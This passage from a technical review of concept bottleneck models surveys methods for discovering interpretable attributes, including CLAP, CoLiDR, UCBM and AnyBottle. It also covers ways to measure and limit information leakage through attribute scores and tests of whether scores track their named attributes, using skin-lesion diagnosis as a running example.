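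Comparing averages gives a first idea of what a linear head would learn. Suppose the diameter dimension averages 0.9 for melanomas and 0.1 for moles, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the dimensions are normally distributed and independent within each group, the best weight for diameter is the difference in means divided by the variance, or 0.8. If the dimensions are correlated, the best weights can be very different, and an attribute with a clear difference in averages can get a weight of zero because another attribute already supplies the same information.

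#### CLAP

CLAP divides the latent dimensions into core factors, which depend on the class, and style factors, which don't. In a chest X-ray, the shape of the heart could be a core factor and the type of scanner a style factor. The head uses only the core factors.

Taeb and colleagues train two encoders with a shared decoder. One encoder receives only the image, and its code feeds the head. The other receives the image and its class labels, and helps to identify the factors. Because both codes have to produce good pictures through the same decoder, training pushes them to agree. After training, the second encoder is no longer needed, so the classifier can handle new images without labels. The full objective, which training maximises, is

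$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLAP}} = \mathcal{L}_p + \mathcal{L}_{cl} - \lambda\rho,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_p$ covers reconstruction and prediction from the image alone, $\mathcal{L}_{cl}$ covers reconstruction with the labels available, and $\rho$ is a penalty on the number of dimensions in use.

Class labels can help with the rotation problem. Suppose diameter and raggedness are independent and normal among both moles and melanomas, and all the standard deviations are 1 except that of diameter among melanomas, which is 2. Rotating the code by 45 degrees leaves the dimensions uncorrelated among moles but gives them a correlation of 0.6 among melanomas. Only the original axes are independent in both groups. If the groups differed only in their averages, the rotated axes would also be independent in both, and the labels wouldn't help.

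Taeb and colleagues prove that, with unlimited noise-free data, CLAP recovers the true core factors up to order and scale and predicts as well as possible. They assume that the core factors are independent within each class, that their distribution changes enough between classes, and that the best classifier belongs to the simple family the designer has chosen.

These assumptions can conflict if the head is strictly linear. In the lesion example, the different standard deviations that make the axes identifiable also add a term of $\tfrac{3}{8}z^2$ to the best melanoma score, where $z$ is diameter. The term is there because melanomas are more common at both extremes of diameter. A linear head can't include it, although a head that adds up one curve per attribute could. Taeb and colleagues nevertheless found that linear heads worked well on all their datasets.

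CLAP was tested on three sets of images of simple objects, with class labels created from two or three known factors, such as size and colour. Its accuracy was above 99%, and traversals showed one factor per dimension. Without the penalty, the model used some dimensions to draw the image and others to predict the class, so traversing a predictive dimension no longer showed what it measured. The penalty prevents this by making each core dimension's links to the decoder and the head shrink together. Recovery of the factors also got worse when each image had only one class label instead of several.

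They then applied CLAP to chest X-rays with 14 yes-or-no disease labels. Its accuracy was 90.3%, close to the 89.8% of CCVAE, a similar method. Most X-rays lack any given disease, so accuracy is a weak measure of how well either method detects disease. The traversals are more informative, because they show that CLAP had separate dimensions for heart shape and lung shape, while both shapes changed together in CCVAE. CLAP also gave lung shape a larger weight for lung infiltration, a buildup of dense material in the lungs, than for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Taeb and colleagues say that only medical experts can judge whether attributes like these are the right ones.

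#### CoLiDR

Sinha and colleagues argue that attributes people care about are often combinations of simpler factors. For example, "black hair" and "blonde hair" share all the features of hair except colour. GlanceNets, an earlier method, ties each labelled attribute to its own latent dimension, so it cannot represent what the two have in common.

CoLiDR starts with a β-VAE of 64 dimensions for simple shapes or 512 for photographs. A small network transforms each dimension separately, and a linear layer combines the results into attributes:

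$$c_i = \sum_j F_{ij}\, a_j(z_j) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $z_j$ is a latent dimension, $a_j$ is the network that transforms it, and $F_{ij}$ is its weight in attribute $i$. Training matches these attributes to human labels. It also requires a second module to recover the latent code from them, and penalises large transformed values so that fewer dimensions matter. Some extra attributes have no human labels and serve only to help this recovery. The linear head doesn't use them, so they aren't a side channel.

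| | Simple shapes (dSprites) | Coloured rooms (Shapes3D) | Celebrity faces | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 92.4% | 91.3% | 82.8% | 53.1% |
| GlanceNets | 93.1% | 91.5% | 81.4% | 51.7% |
| CoLiDR with β-VAE | 92.9% | 91.6% | 82.8% | 52.1% |

Grouping the factors makes almost no difference to accuracy. On the animal photographs, where backgrounds vary a lot and the VAE separated the factors poorly, the ordinary bottleneck did best. CoLiDR's potential advantage is that a person can trace "black hair" back to the dimensions behind it. On faces, heatmaps for the two most important dimensions of an easily visible attribute overlapped the correct image region by 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale, against 0.31 for the ordinary bottleneck. But CoLiDR still needs attribute labels, and avoiding them is the main reason for discovering attributes.

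### Comparison with labelled attributes

Kazhdan and colleagues compared concept bottlenecks trained on labels with VAEs trained on pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. They used dSprites and Shapes3D, datasets in which every factor is known. Both methods needed supervision for almost 40% of the training images to exceed 60% average accuracy on the attributes, though the bottlenecks generally needed less supervision than the VAEs.

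Kazhdan and colleagues measured the VAEs' accuracy fairly generously. They trained boosted decision trees on the whole latent code, so an attribute spread over several dimensions still counted. They left out VAEs trained on single unlabelled images because those use no attribute labels, so we can't tell from this comparison how the fully unsupervised lesion models would have done.

Kazhdan and colleagues' second finding applies more directly to those models. They call an attribute *loud* if changing it alters the image a lot. They compared two versions of dSprites with the same attributes and the same number of values for each. Shapes could appear at four positions along each axis, which were widely spaced in one version and close together in the other. The VAE learned shape, size and rotation much less well when the wide spacing made position loud. This agrees with the earlier calculation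 that a VAE favours factors that change many pixels. The label-trained bottleneck was far less sensitive to the spacing, since it has a separate error term for each attribute.

They also extracted attributes from the internal activations of classifiers already trained on a task, using only 500 images with attribute labels. This gave good task predictions, but the extracted attributes were less accurate when the task depended less on their exact values. A network can learn to recognise hearts, for example, without learning to distinguish squares from ovals. Attributes taken from a diagnostic network could have the same problem, so they may be poor inputs for a different diagnosis.

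### Heads for large dictionaries

Most current methods start with a large pretrained network and a dictionary of hundreds or thousands of attributes. The main problem is then keeping each explanation short.

Schrodi and colleagues' method, UCBM, extracts its dictionary from an image classifier by non-negative matrix factorisation. It needs no attribute labels, but it uses class labels twice, once to train the original classifier and again to train the head. UCBM compares an image's activations with each dictionary vector and passes the resulting similarity $s_j$ through a gate:

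$$\pi_j = \max(0,\, s_j - o_j).$$

The model learns an offset $o_j$ for each attribute during training. If the offset is 1.5, a similarity of 2.0 becomes 0.5 and a similarity of 1.2 becomes 0. A linear head uses only the attributes that pass the gate, so the selection varies from image to image. Training penalises both the gate's outputs and the head's weights. It also switches off a random fifth of the gate's outputs at each step, because the head otherwise relied too heavily on single attributes.

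On ImageNet, UCBM used an average of 21 of its 3,000 attributes per image. Without the gate and the random switching, it used nearly all of them, and accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 79.6%. The gate helped less on birds, where a typical prediction still used 81 of 200 attributes.

UCBM has no automatic naming step, so Schrodi and colleagues named the attributes for ten ImageNet classes by hand. They then tried to correct individual errors, such as one involving an electric ray, by asking GPT-4o to suggest changes to the head's weights. The suggested changes were often too large and made other predictions wrong. Scaling down the changes helped, but the researchers chose the scale using the test images, so the published corrections are a best case.

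Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, build a head without training it. Their method, U-F²-CBM, starts from an existing image classifier and trains a small network to map its image features into a text encoder's vector space. This step uses the classifier's own predictions in place of class labels, though the classifier itself learned from labelled images. The attributes are 20,000 common English words, minus class names and close synonyms, so the method doesn't discover them.

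An image's score for a word is the similarity between their vectors. The head's weight from that word to a class is the similarity between the word and the class name. If $\tilde{f}$ is the converted image vector and the rows of $C$ and $U$ are the vectors for the words and class names, the class scores are

$$(\tilde{f}\,C^{\top})(C\,U^{\top}) = \tilde{f}\,(C^{\top}C)\,U^{\top}.$$

The best version was 86.4% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for the original classifier. As with the SAE bottlenecks, this accuracy is only weak evidence that the words are good explanations. If $C^{\top}C$ were a multiple of the identity matrix, the words would have no effect on the predicted class. With 20,000 random vectors in the text encoder's 384 dimensions, $C^{\top}C$ would be close to a multiple of the identity, so even a list of meaningless words should give accurate predictions.

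The weights also reflect how people use words, which may differ from what the classifier looks for. The words associated with the class "drake", a male duck, include "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder links "drake" to the musician Drake. Sammani and colleagues say that such mistakes make up only about 0.01% of the total score and that "duck" is also among the top words.

They found more useful evidence in an image of a dumbbell, where the leading attribute was a lifting arm, reflecting a known bias of ImageNet classifiers. They also tested the method on 140 bird photographs. Reducing the influence of words unrelated to birds raised accuracy from about 53% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

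### AnyBottle

AnyBottle, which Stammer and colleagues published in October 2026, selects a short list of attributes for each task. It starts with a frozen image or language model, an SAE dictionary and a *teacher*, which is an ordinary classifier trained on the frozen model's features. The method needs class labels but no attribute labels. The dictionary for images has 8,192 entries, and an entry's score for an image is its highest strength on any patch.

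The selection starts with the entry that best explains the teacher's outputs, or with one entry per class when there are many classes. It then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the selected attributes to the teacher's outputs by least squares. The *residual* $R$ is the part they can't explain.
2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find the patches that affect the teacher's prediction but not the current head's.
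3. Shortlist dictionary entries that are strongly active on those patches in several images.
4. Add the entry that best matches the residual, then retrain the head.

The score in step 4 for an entry with strengths $c_j$ across all images is

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}.$$

Suppose there are four images and one class, and the teacher's outputs differ from the fitted values by 2, 1, −1 and −2. An entry active at strength 1 on only the first two images scores $3/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.1. An entry active on only the first and third scores about 0.7. An entry active on all four scores 0, because its value is the same on every image and can't account for variation in the teacher's outputs.

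For the everyday objects, the eleventh round added an entry for toothed chains, which helped classify chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped classify golf balls. Selection stops when the head is about as accurate as the teacher, when further entries no longer help, or when it reaches a fixed limit.

Stammer and colleagues then retrain the head with *nested dropout*. At each training step, they pick a random length, keep that many attributes from the start of the list and set the rest to zero. The head learns to predict from the first five attributes, the first twenty or the whole list. For a new image, it can use the attributes in order and stop once its confidence passes a threshold. It needed only two active attributes to reach 90% confidence on one gorilla image, and 14 to reach 95% on a polar bear image. This gives short explanations for easy images, but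 the head can be wrong even when its confidence is high, and an attribute further down the list might have changed its prediction.

The table compares AnyBottle with a version that picks attributes at random. Each gap is the difference between a model's accuracy and the teacher's, in percentage points, averaged over the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Images | AnyBottle: attributes | AnyBottle: gap | Random: attributes | Random: gap |
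|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday objects | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 skin lesion types | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

Random selection was about as accurate as AnyBottle on the first five datasets, but it needed more attributes. Almost all of AnyBottle's average accuracy gain comes from skin lesions. Its more general benefit is a shorter list of clearer attributes. On a measure of how similar an attribute's top examples are to each other, AnyBottle averaged 0.362 and random selection averaged 0.272.

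Stammer and colleagues also removed the parts of the selection one after another. The full method used 145 attributes on average. Removing the filter that discards entries found in too few images raised this to 166, and also removing the search for overlooked patches raised it to 191. Consistency and average accuracy fell at each step, so both parts seem to help, though not on every dataset.

The results are most striking on text, where about 100 attributes did at least as well as tens of thousands. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, 94 attributes gave an accuracy of 90.4%, the same as a linear classifier on all 31,477 active SAE entries. On sentences from medical abstracts, 100 attributes reached 76.0%, compared with 73.6% for 25,893. A person could plausibly review 100 attributes, although in the earlier tests, their descriptions predicted the activations only moderately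 well.

These results depend on a good teacher. When the teacher was a small language model prompted to name the category, AnyBottle chose 30 attributes for AG News and reached 70.5% accuracy, while a linear classifier on all the active SAE entries reached 88.3%. The class labels were enough to train a much better classifier, but the attribute selection followed a teacher that was barely 70% accurate.

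Skin lesions were the hardest case. The list has 447 attributes for only seven classes, so a linear head on it has 3,129 weights. The classifier needed 135 attributes to reach 90% of the full list's accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Stammer and colleagues think this is because the classes are difficult and unevenly represented and the teacher is weak. The attributes were also the least consistent of the six datasets. One was named "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", which describes the skin around a lesion rather than the lesion. Discover-then-Name came closer to its own teacher's accuracy on lesions, but used about ten times as many attributes.

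AnyBottle also can't select an attribute that is missing from its dictionary, even if the teacher relies on it. Because it selects whatever explains the teacher, it copies the teacher's shortcuts. If a lesion classifier has learned that coloured calibration patches indicate a harmless mole, an entry for those patches will explain part of its output, so AnyBottle is likely to select it. A short list gives a reviewer a better chance of noticing such an entry, but only if the entry's name mentions the patches. Stammer and colleagues warn that a compact, coherent list doesn't prove that the teacher is free of shortcuts.

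## Detecting information that passes outside the named attributes

Suppose every lesion in a dataset has a ragged border, and a network scores "ragged border" at 0.6 for moles and 0.9 for melanomas. If any score above 0.5 counts as a yes, the network is right about every border. But a classifier head with a cut-off at 0.75 also gets every diagnosis right. It would explain each melanoma diagnosis by the ragged border, although the moles have ragged borders too. The head actually separates the classes by the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, which isn't part of what "ragged border" means.

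### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, divide leakage into two kinds. Let $C_i$ be the true value of attribute $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ its score and $Y$ the class. *Concept-to-label leakage* means that the score is more informative about the class than the true attribute is:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y) > 0.$$

*Inter-concept leakage* means that the score is more informative about a different attribute $j$ than the true attribute is:

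$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) - I(C_i; C_j) > 0.$$

In the lesion example, the true attribute is "yes" for every image, so it carries no information about the diagnosis. If half the lesions are melanomas, the diagnosis has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the "ragged border" score removes all of it, so the concept-to-label leakage is 1 bit. The score would also have inter-concept leakage if it were higher for wide lesions than for equally ragged narrow ones. A real correlation between width and raggedness doesn't count as leakage, because the formula subtracts it.

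*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses a slightly different quantity,

$$I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C),$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the class. This is what the scores add for someone who already knows the true attributes. It is also 1 bit in the lesion example, but the two measures can disagree. Imagine four equally common diagnoses that depend on whether the border is ragged and whether the colour is dark, with the two attributes independent. If the "ragged border" score actually tracks colour, it gives 1 bit about the diagnosis, exactly as much as the true border would. The difference is then zero, while the conditional measure is 1 bit.

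All of these formulas need the true attribute $C$. An attribute discovered without labels, such as the sixth dimension of a lesion code, has no true value apart from itself, so we can't calculate its leakage until someone names it. If it is named "ragged border", dermatologists can label the borders in a sample of images and compare their labels with the dimension's values.

The form of those labels also affects the result. If the melanomas' borders are more ragged than the moles', 0.6 and 0.9 may be accurate measurements, and the apparent leakage disappears when the labels use a scale instead of yes or no. If the labels contain mistakes, even a perfect score will seem to leak, because it carries information about the true attribute that the labels lack.

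Both measures of concept-to-label leakage can also miss it when the attribute and the class always occur together. In the coloured digits of Klein and colleagues, hue identified the digit perfectly, so a dimension named "hue" couldn't add any information about the digit. Its measured leakage would be zero even though it also encoded the digit, and only testing on digits in new colours would reveal this.

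### The 2021 demonstrations

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found that attribute scores carry more information than the attributes themselves, and that even accurate scores can draw on the wrong parts of an image. The researchers attributed the extra information to joint training and suggested training the first stage without the class labels.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that training the attribute network first doesn't stop extra information from passing through its scores. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two attributes, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using those two scores. The images contained no 4s or 5s, so the true attributes were always "no" and would have allowed only 50% accuracy, but the second network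 reached 69%.

This happens because the scores are continuous. An image's "is a 4" score depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary around 4s, so it gives a rough position for every digit. The score correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images vary, which alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Attributes discovered without labels have the same weakness. Training a VAE or SAE doesn't encourage the scores to encode diagnoses, but a classifier head can still recover diagnoses from them. Even meaningless attributes can leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues defined attributes by random boundaries through the data and found that the scores still leaked, with more leakage as the number of attributes grew.

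In a further experiment, three independent attributes determined the class, which was positive if at least two of them were. A bottleneck received labels for only two. The true values of those two leave the class undecided half the time, so the best AUC they allow is 0.875. (AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999, and each of its two scores predicted the missing attribute with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a third, unlabelled score to hold the missing information didn't fix this. The third score did not consistently match the missing attribute and sometimes carried information about the other two.

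Removing correlations between dimensions didn't prevent leakage either, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In a model with decorrelated dimensions, Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict each of three attributes from any single dimension. This is a reason not to rely on DIP-VAE's covariance penalty or whitening to keep attributes separate. The models in both experiments also misrepresented how much each attribute mattered to the class.

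Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using leakage to check the attributes. If continuous scores predict the class much better than yes-or-no versions of the same scores, the attributes may be irrelevant or too coarse. This comparison needs no attribute labels, so it also works for discovered attributes.

### Tests with meaningless attributes

Another test for leakage is to replace the attributes with nonsense and retrain the classifier. If accuracy barely falls, the original accuracy was not evidence that the attributes mattered.

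In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built bottlenecks on two lists of attributes, one of random letter strings and the other of words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. Bottlenecks built on either list were more than 85% accurate on 100 ImageNet classes. The leading attributes for one image were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

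These bottlenecks compute the attribute scores as $W_c f(x)$ and the class scores as $W_f W_c f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the image's vector. As with the SAE bottlenecks, the two linear steps combine into a single linear map, so with enough attributes the head can make the same predictions whatever the attributes are named.

Tapli and colleagues address this problem by putting a nonlinear step inside the first stage. This makes the classifier more sensitive to its attributes but doesn't stop the leakage. Replacing sensible attributes with nonsense lowers the nonlinear model's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, from 85.5% to about 60%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

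They also propose a check that doesn't require training a classifier. For each image, it takes the 100 best-matching attributes, turns their similarity scores into shares that add up to 1, and calculates the entropy. Equal shares would give $\ln 100$, or 4.61. On ImageNet, the average was 3.66 for sensible attributes, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller on birds, with averages of 4.31 for the human-labelled attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The check can flag an irrelevant list of attributes, but relevant attributes can still leak information.

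Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, shuffles the attribute labels, giving each training image another image's complete set, and trains the model from scratch. The labels still occur in the usual combinations, but they no longer describe the image or predict its class, so a classifier that depends on their meaning should do no better than chance.

With shuffled attribute labels, accuracy on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%, varied widely between models. It fell to 1.0% for a bottleneck with binary scores and for Park's own method, and to 5.0% for a bottleneck that models the correlations between attributes. Label-free CBM, which takes its attributes from a language model and its labels from CLIP, scored 65.3% with shuffled labels and 64.8% with the correct ones.

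Label-free CBM normally discards attributes that its first stage can't learn to predict. That filter would have removed every shuffled attribute, so Park switched it off. The result therefore shows that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on having correct attributes, but it doesn't show that the model's scores are meaningless when the labels are correct.

Park's second test gives the head the true value of every attribute, which should raise accuracy if the head relies on the attributes' meanings. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1% for the binary bottleneck but fell sharply for Label-free CBM. In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, correcting 50 of Label-free CBM's 143 attributes lowered its accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%.

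A VAE or an SAE has no attribute labels to shuffle. One could replace its dictionary with random vectors, but a linear head would probably stay accurate for the reason above, so the test would reveal little about the original attributes. Shuffling is more useful for methods that rebuild attributes from their names. M-CBM, for example, trains its attribute scores on GPT-4.1's marks, so one could shuffle the marks and retrain.

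### Binary scores and side channels

The simplest remedy is to round the scores to 0 or 1. Both 0.6 and 0.9 become 1, so the head can no longer use the border score to separate moles from melanomas. In Park's comparison, binary scores lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on birds, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. These losses are small, but a binary classifier may also need more attributes, as Stammer and colleagues found.

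Parisini and colleagues consider a bottleneck free of leakage by definition if its scores are binary and its two stages are trained independently. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no attributes captured a surprising amount of information about their images. Ten such attributes can sort images into 1,024 groups, and an image's group may reveal its class. Park's shuffling test might not detect this leakage. With shuffled labels, a model can do no better than predict each attribute's overall frequency, so its yes-or-no answers carry almost no information about the image, but with real labels, the pattern of mistakes could still reveal the class.

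Discovered attributes also have no labels to show where "no" ends and "yes" begins. Rounding "ragged border" with a cut-off of 0.75 would turn it into an exact copy of the diagnosis, so it seems safer to set cut-offs without looking at the classes.

A side channel is an extra network that lets a classifier use information the attributes lack. Explanations list its contribution as "other". But as Mahinpei and colleagues showed with their unlabelled score, the named scores can still leak information if we train everything together. A more careful procedure would train and freeze the named scores and their head first, then train the side channel only on what they fail to predict. The explanation would still have an unexplained part, but we could see how large it was.

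### Penalties on extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual training objective rewards a score for containing its attribute but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. A score that somehow encoded the whole image would satisfy the objective equally well. They add a penalty on

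$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j),$$

the information about the image $X$ that the score $Z_j$ still carries once the attribute is known. For a yes-or-no attribute, this amounts to penalising the squared distance between the score and a fixed target, which is 3 if the attribute is present and −3 if it is absent.

On the logit scale, the lesion scores of 0.6 and 0.9 are about 0.4 and 2.2. Their squared distances from 3 are 6.7 and 0.6, so the penalty pushes both towards 3 and shrinks the difference that revealed the diagnosis.

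The penalty also addresses a problem with interventions. A probability of exactly 1 has an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues set a corrected attribute to the 95th percentile of its scores instead. In the lesion example, if a doctor confirms that a mole has a ragged border, the border's score rises from 0.6 to the 95th percentile, 0.9. The diagnosis then changes to melanoma, even though the classifier was already right about the border. The penalty gives "present" a single value, so confirming a correct prediction should change very little.

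*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) penalises the total information that the attribute scores carry about the image. It measures leakage with two impurity scores from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, one for individual attributes and one for impurity spread across the whole set. For a jointly trained bottleneck on birds, the penalty lowered the individual score from 4.7 to 2.0 but the whole-set score only from 66.3 to 62.3, while accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.6%. On a set of animal photographs, accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +0.3 points, depending on the model and the version of the penalty.

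Missing attributes had a larger effect than the penalty. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the half of the bird attributes that best predicted the species, the first impurity score rose from 4.7 to 16.3 without the penalty, and was still 13.2 with the penalty. Parisini and colleagues also list incomplete attributes among the main causes of leakage, along with weak training on the attributes, overly expressive scores and a head of the wrong form. For example, if the head is linear and the rule is "a heart or large, but not both", joint training may distort the scores until the head can represent the rule.

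Both penalties were designed for models with attribute labels. Almudévar and colleagues' version can't be calculated without them, so a discovered attribute would need a name and a set of labelled images before the penalty could be applied to it.

### GlanceNets

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) combine a VAE with attribute labels and a way of rejecting unfamiliar images. The linear head uses only the dimensions tied to labelled factors, while the others only help to reconstruct the image. Training is meant to separate the factors and also to produce *alignment*, meaning that each dimension rises or falls steadily with its factor. With the same number of labels, GlanceNets were usually better aligned than ordinary bottlenecks and about as accurate.

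Marconato and colleagues view leakage as a problem of unfamiliar data. If a network has learned "is a 4" and "is a 5" only from 4s and 5s, its scores for an 8 have no defined meaning, but a classifier head can still use them to make predictions. More labels for 4s and 5s don't help. GlanceNets therefore reject an image if the VAE reconstructs it badly or if its code is far from the typical code of every class. The thresholds accept about 95% of the training images.

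They repeated the odd-or-even experiment, training the attributes on 4s and 5s and testing on the other digits. They measured leakage as twice the distance between the accuracy and 50%, so that 0% means guessing and 100% means a perfect classifier. In a second test, the class depended on an object's position, which had barely varied while the network was learning shape, size and rotation.

| | Odd or even digits | Position of a shape |
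|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | 2% | Close to 0% |

Without rejection, the aligned VAE leaked at least as much as the ordinary bottleneck, so disentanglement alone gives no protection here. Rejection replaces the prediction with a random label, which removes the leaked information from the output but not from the scores. It could be useful when a lesion classifier receives images from a new camera or of an unfamiliar skin condition. It wouldn't help in the opening example, where all the lesions look like the training images and the scores still reveal the diagnosis.

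### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Attribute lists usually omit something the task needs, so a classifier without leakage must be less accurate, even if its attribute scores are perfect. Discovered attributes have the same problem, since classifiers built on them are also usually less accurate than unrestricted networks.

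The paper therefore distinguishes *benign leakage*, in which each attribute's representation has two parts. One part, $\bar{C}_i$, holds the attribute, and an intervention changes only this part. The other, $R_i$, holds additional information. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: the additional parts contain nearly all the information about the class that the attributes lack, so $I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$.
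- *Localisation*: once everything else in the bottleneck is known, $\bar{C}_i$ adds as much about the class as the true attribute would.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. The term measures the class prediction error after replacing every attribute score with its true value and leaving the additional information unchanged. The head therefore has to learn how the true values relate to the class, and the additional information has to supply whatever else is needed to predict it. Under idealised assumptions, minimising this term provably achieves sufficiency. Localisation has no such proof and relies on the hypothesis that networks tend to learn the simplest solution available.

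The main experiment used the bird dataset with only 22 of its 112 attributes. The leaky model's bottleneck contained 500 unlabelled numbers as well as the 22 attribute scores.

| | Leak-free model | Leaky model with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| AUC for the attributes | 93.9% | 93.7% |

Correcting attributes also improved the leaky model, which still performed much better than the leak-free one. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' heads and found that 4.31 of them matched on average. For two leak-free models with different seeds, the average was 4.45. Without the extra term, the overlap fell to 2.01. Corrections had little effect on several other leaky models.

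Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that critics must define interpretability before calling leaky models less interpretable, since such models do about as well or better on the usual measures. Doctors also give partial explanations, and a partial explanation from an accurate classifier may be more useful than a full one from a classifier that is usually wrong.

This is a good argument against banning leakage, and the gain of nearly 26 points is large. But that gain also means the leaky model was right where the leak-free one was wrong on at least a quarter of the test images, and the 22 scores may not show why. The overlap in weights doesn't tell us whether they do, because the size of a weight depends on the units of its input, and 500 small contributions can add up to more than five large ones.

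Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that incomplete attributes limit the explanations of leak-free models too. That seems only partly right, because a leak-free model's attribute scores fully account for its prediction, even when the attributes are too incomplete to determine the bird's true species. If the prediction is wrong, a reader can see which scores led to the mistake.

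Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a classifier that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using attributes such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the attributes, so the classifier may learn to encode signs of spread in the "grade" score. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread as well. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts well-controlled leakage about the class when the attributes are incomplete, but rejects leakage between attributes in all cases.

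Like Almudévar and colleagues' penalty, the extra training term needs true attribute values, which aren't available for attributes discovered without labels. If the leaked information is in separate numbers, as in the bird experiment, an explanation can include how many points those numbers contributed. But if it is inside the "ragged border" score, a doctor can't tell whether a high score comes from the border or from a calibration patch beside the lesion.

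## Testing whether predictions follow the attributes as named

A doctor who suspects that a "smooth border" score really comes from a calibration patch can check by editing the photograph. Painting over the patch should leave the score alone, and roughening the border should lower it. Other tests change the scores or examine which images and image regions produce them. Each test can refute a different claim:

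| Test | Claim that a bad result refutes |
|---|---|
| Change the attribute in the image and watch its score | The score measures what its name says |
| Find where in the image the evidence for a score lies | The score comes from the part of the image that shows the attribute |
| Delete attributes in order of influence and watch accuracy | A short list of attributes accounts for the predictions |
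| Compare the images that score highest | The attribute has a single meaning |
| Change the score and watch the prediction | The classifier uses the attribute as its name suggests |

A classifier can pass several of these tests even when an attribute is misnamed. Suppose the "smooth border" score actually comes from the patch. Changing the score will still change the diagnosis, deleting it will reduce accuracy, and its top examples will look alike because they all contain patches. Only the first two tests are likely to expose the mistake.

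### Changing the attribute in the image

Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, created 38,400 images of birds that each have one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to ignore the change and draw an ordinary blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two images from the same starting noise, one of the altered jay and one of another bird with a yellow crown. Early in the process, wherever the generator's noise estimates for the two images are similar, the method replaces both with their average, which pulls the jay towards a yellow crown. It then reduces this averaging and finally discards the second bird.

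Even with this method, good edits were hard to get. The team generated 500 images for each combination of species and attribute, and kept the 50 with the highest confidence scores from a vision-language model. Human checks then eliminated about half of the 1,485 combinations.

They then tested bottlenecks that had learned the attributes from labelled photographs of real birds:

| | Detects the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute |
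|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| Independently trained bottleneck | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Jointly trained bottleneck | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% |

The first two bottlenecks got about 96% of the same attributes right on real photographs. On the edited photographs, they were more likely to predict a blue jay's normal crown colour than the colour shown. Bader and colleagues conclude that such models recognise the species and predict the attributes associated with it. This is natural for them to learn, since every bird of a species has the same attribute labels in training.

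Bader and colleagues also describe the models as worse than chance at detecting the new attribute. That comparison has limited value because chance here means 50%, and a model that rarely outputs "yes" will score below that whatever it has learned. One of their models detected the new attribute 0.4% of the time and never predicted the old one. It is better to read the columns for the new and old attributes together.

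Alshami and colleagues repeated the test in *CBM-Bench* with six label-trained models. These detected 28% to 34% of the new attributes and still reported 39% to 50% of the old ones. One of the six, a concept embedding model, had done much better in the original study.

Models like CLIP also did poorly. When they had to choose one option from a list, such as a crown colour, they were right 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 9% for random guessing. They chose the old attribute 18% to 27% of the time. Many of the dictionaries in earlier sections rewrite CLIP's vectors, so their entries may also tend to reflect what usually goes with an object. However, the test compared images with attribute names, so it doesn't measure dictionary entries directly.

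Invisible changes may also alter the scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes attacks that add or erase an attribute in a model's explanation without changing the predicted class.

### Where the evidence lies

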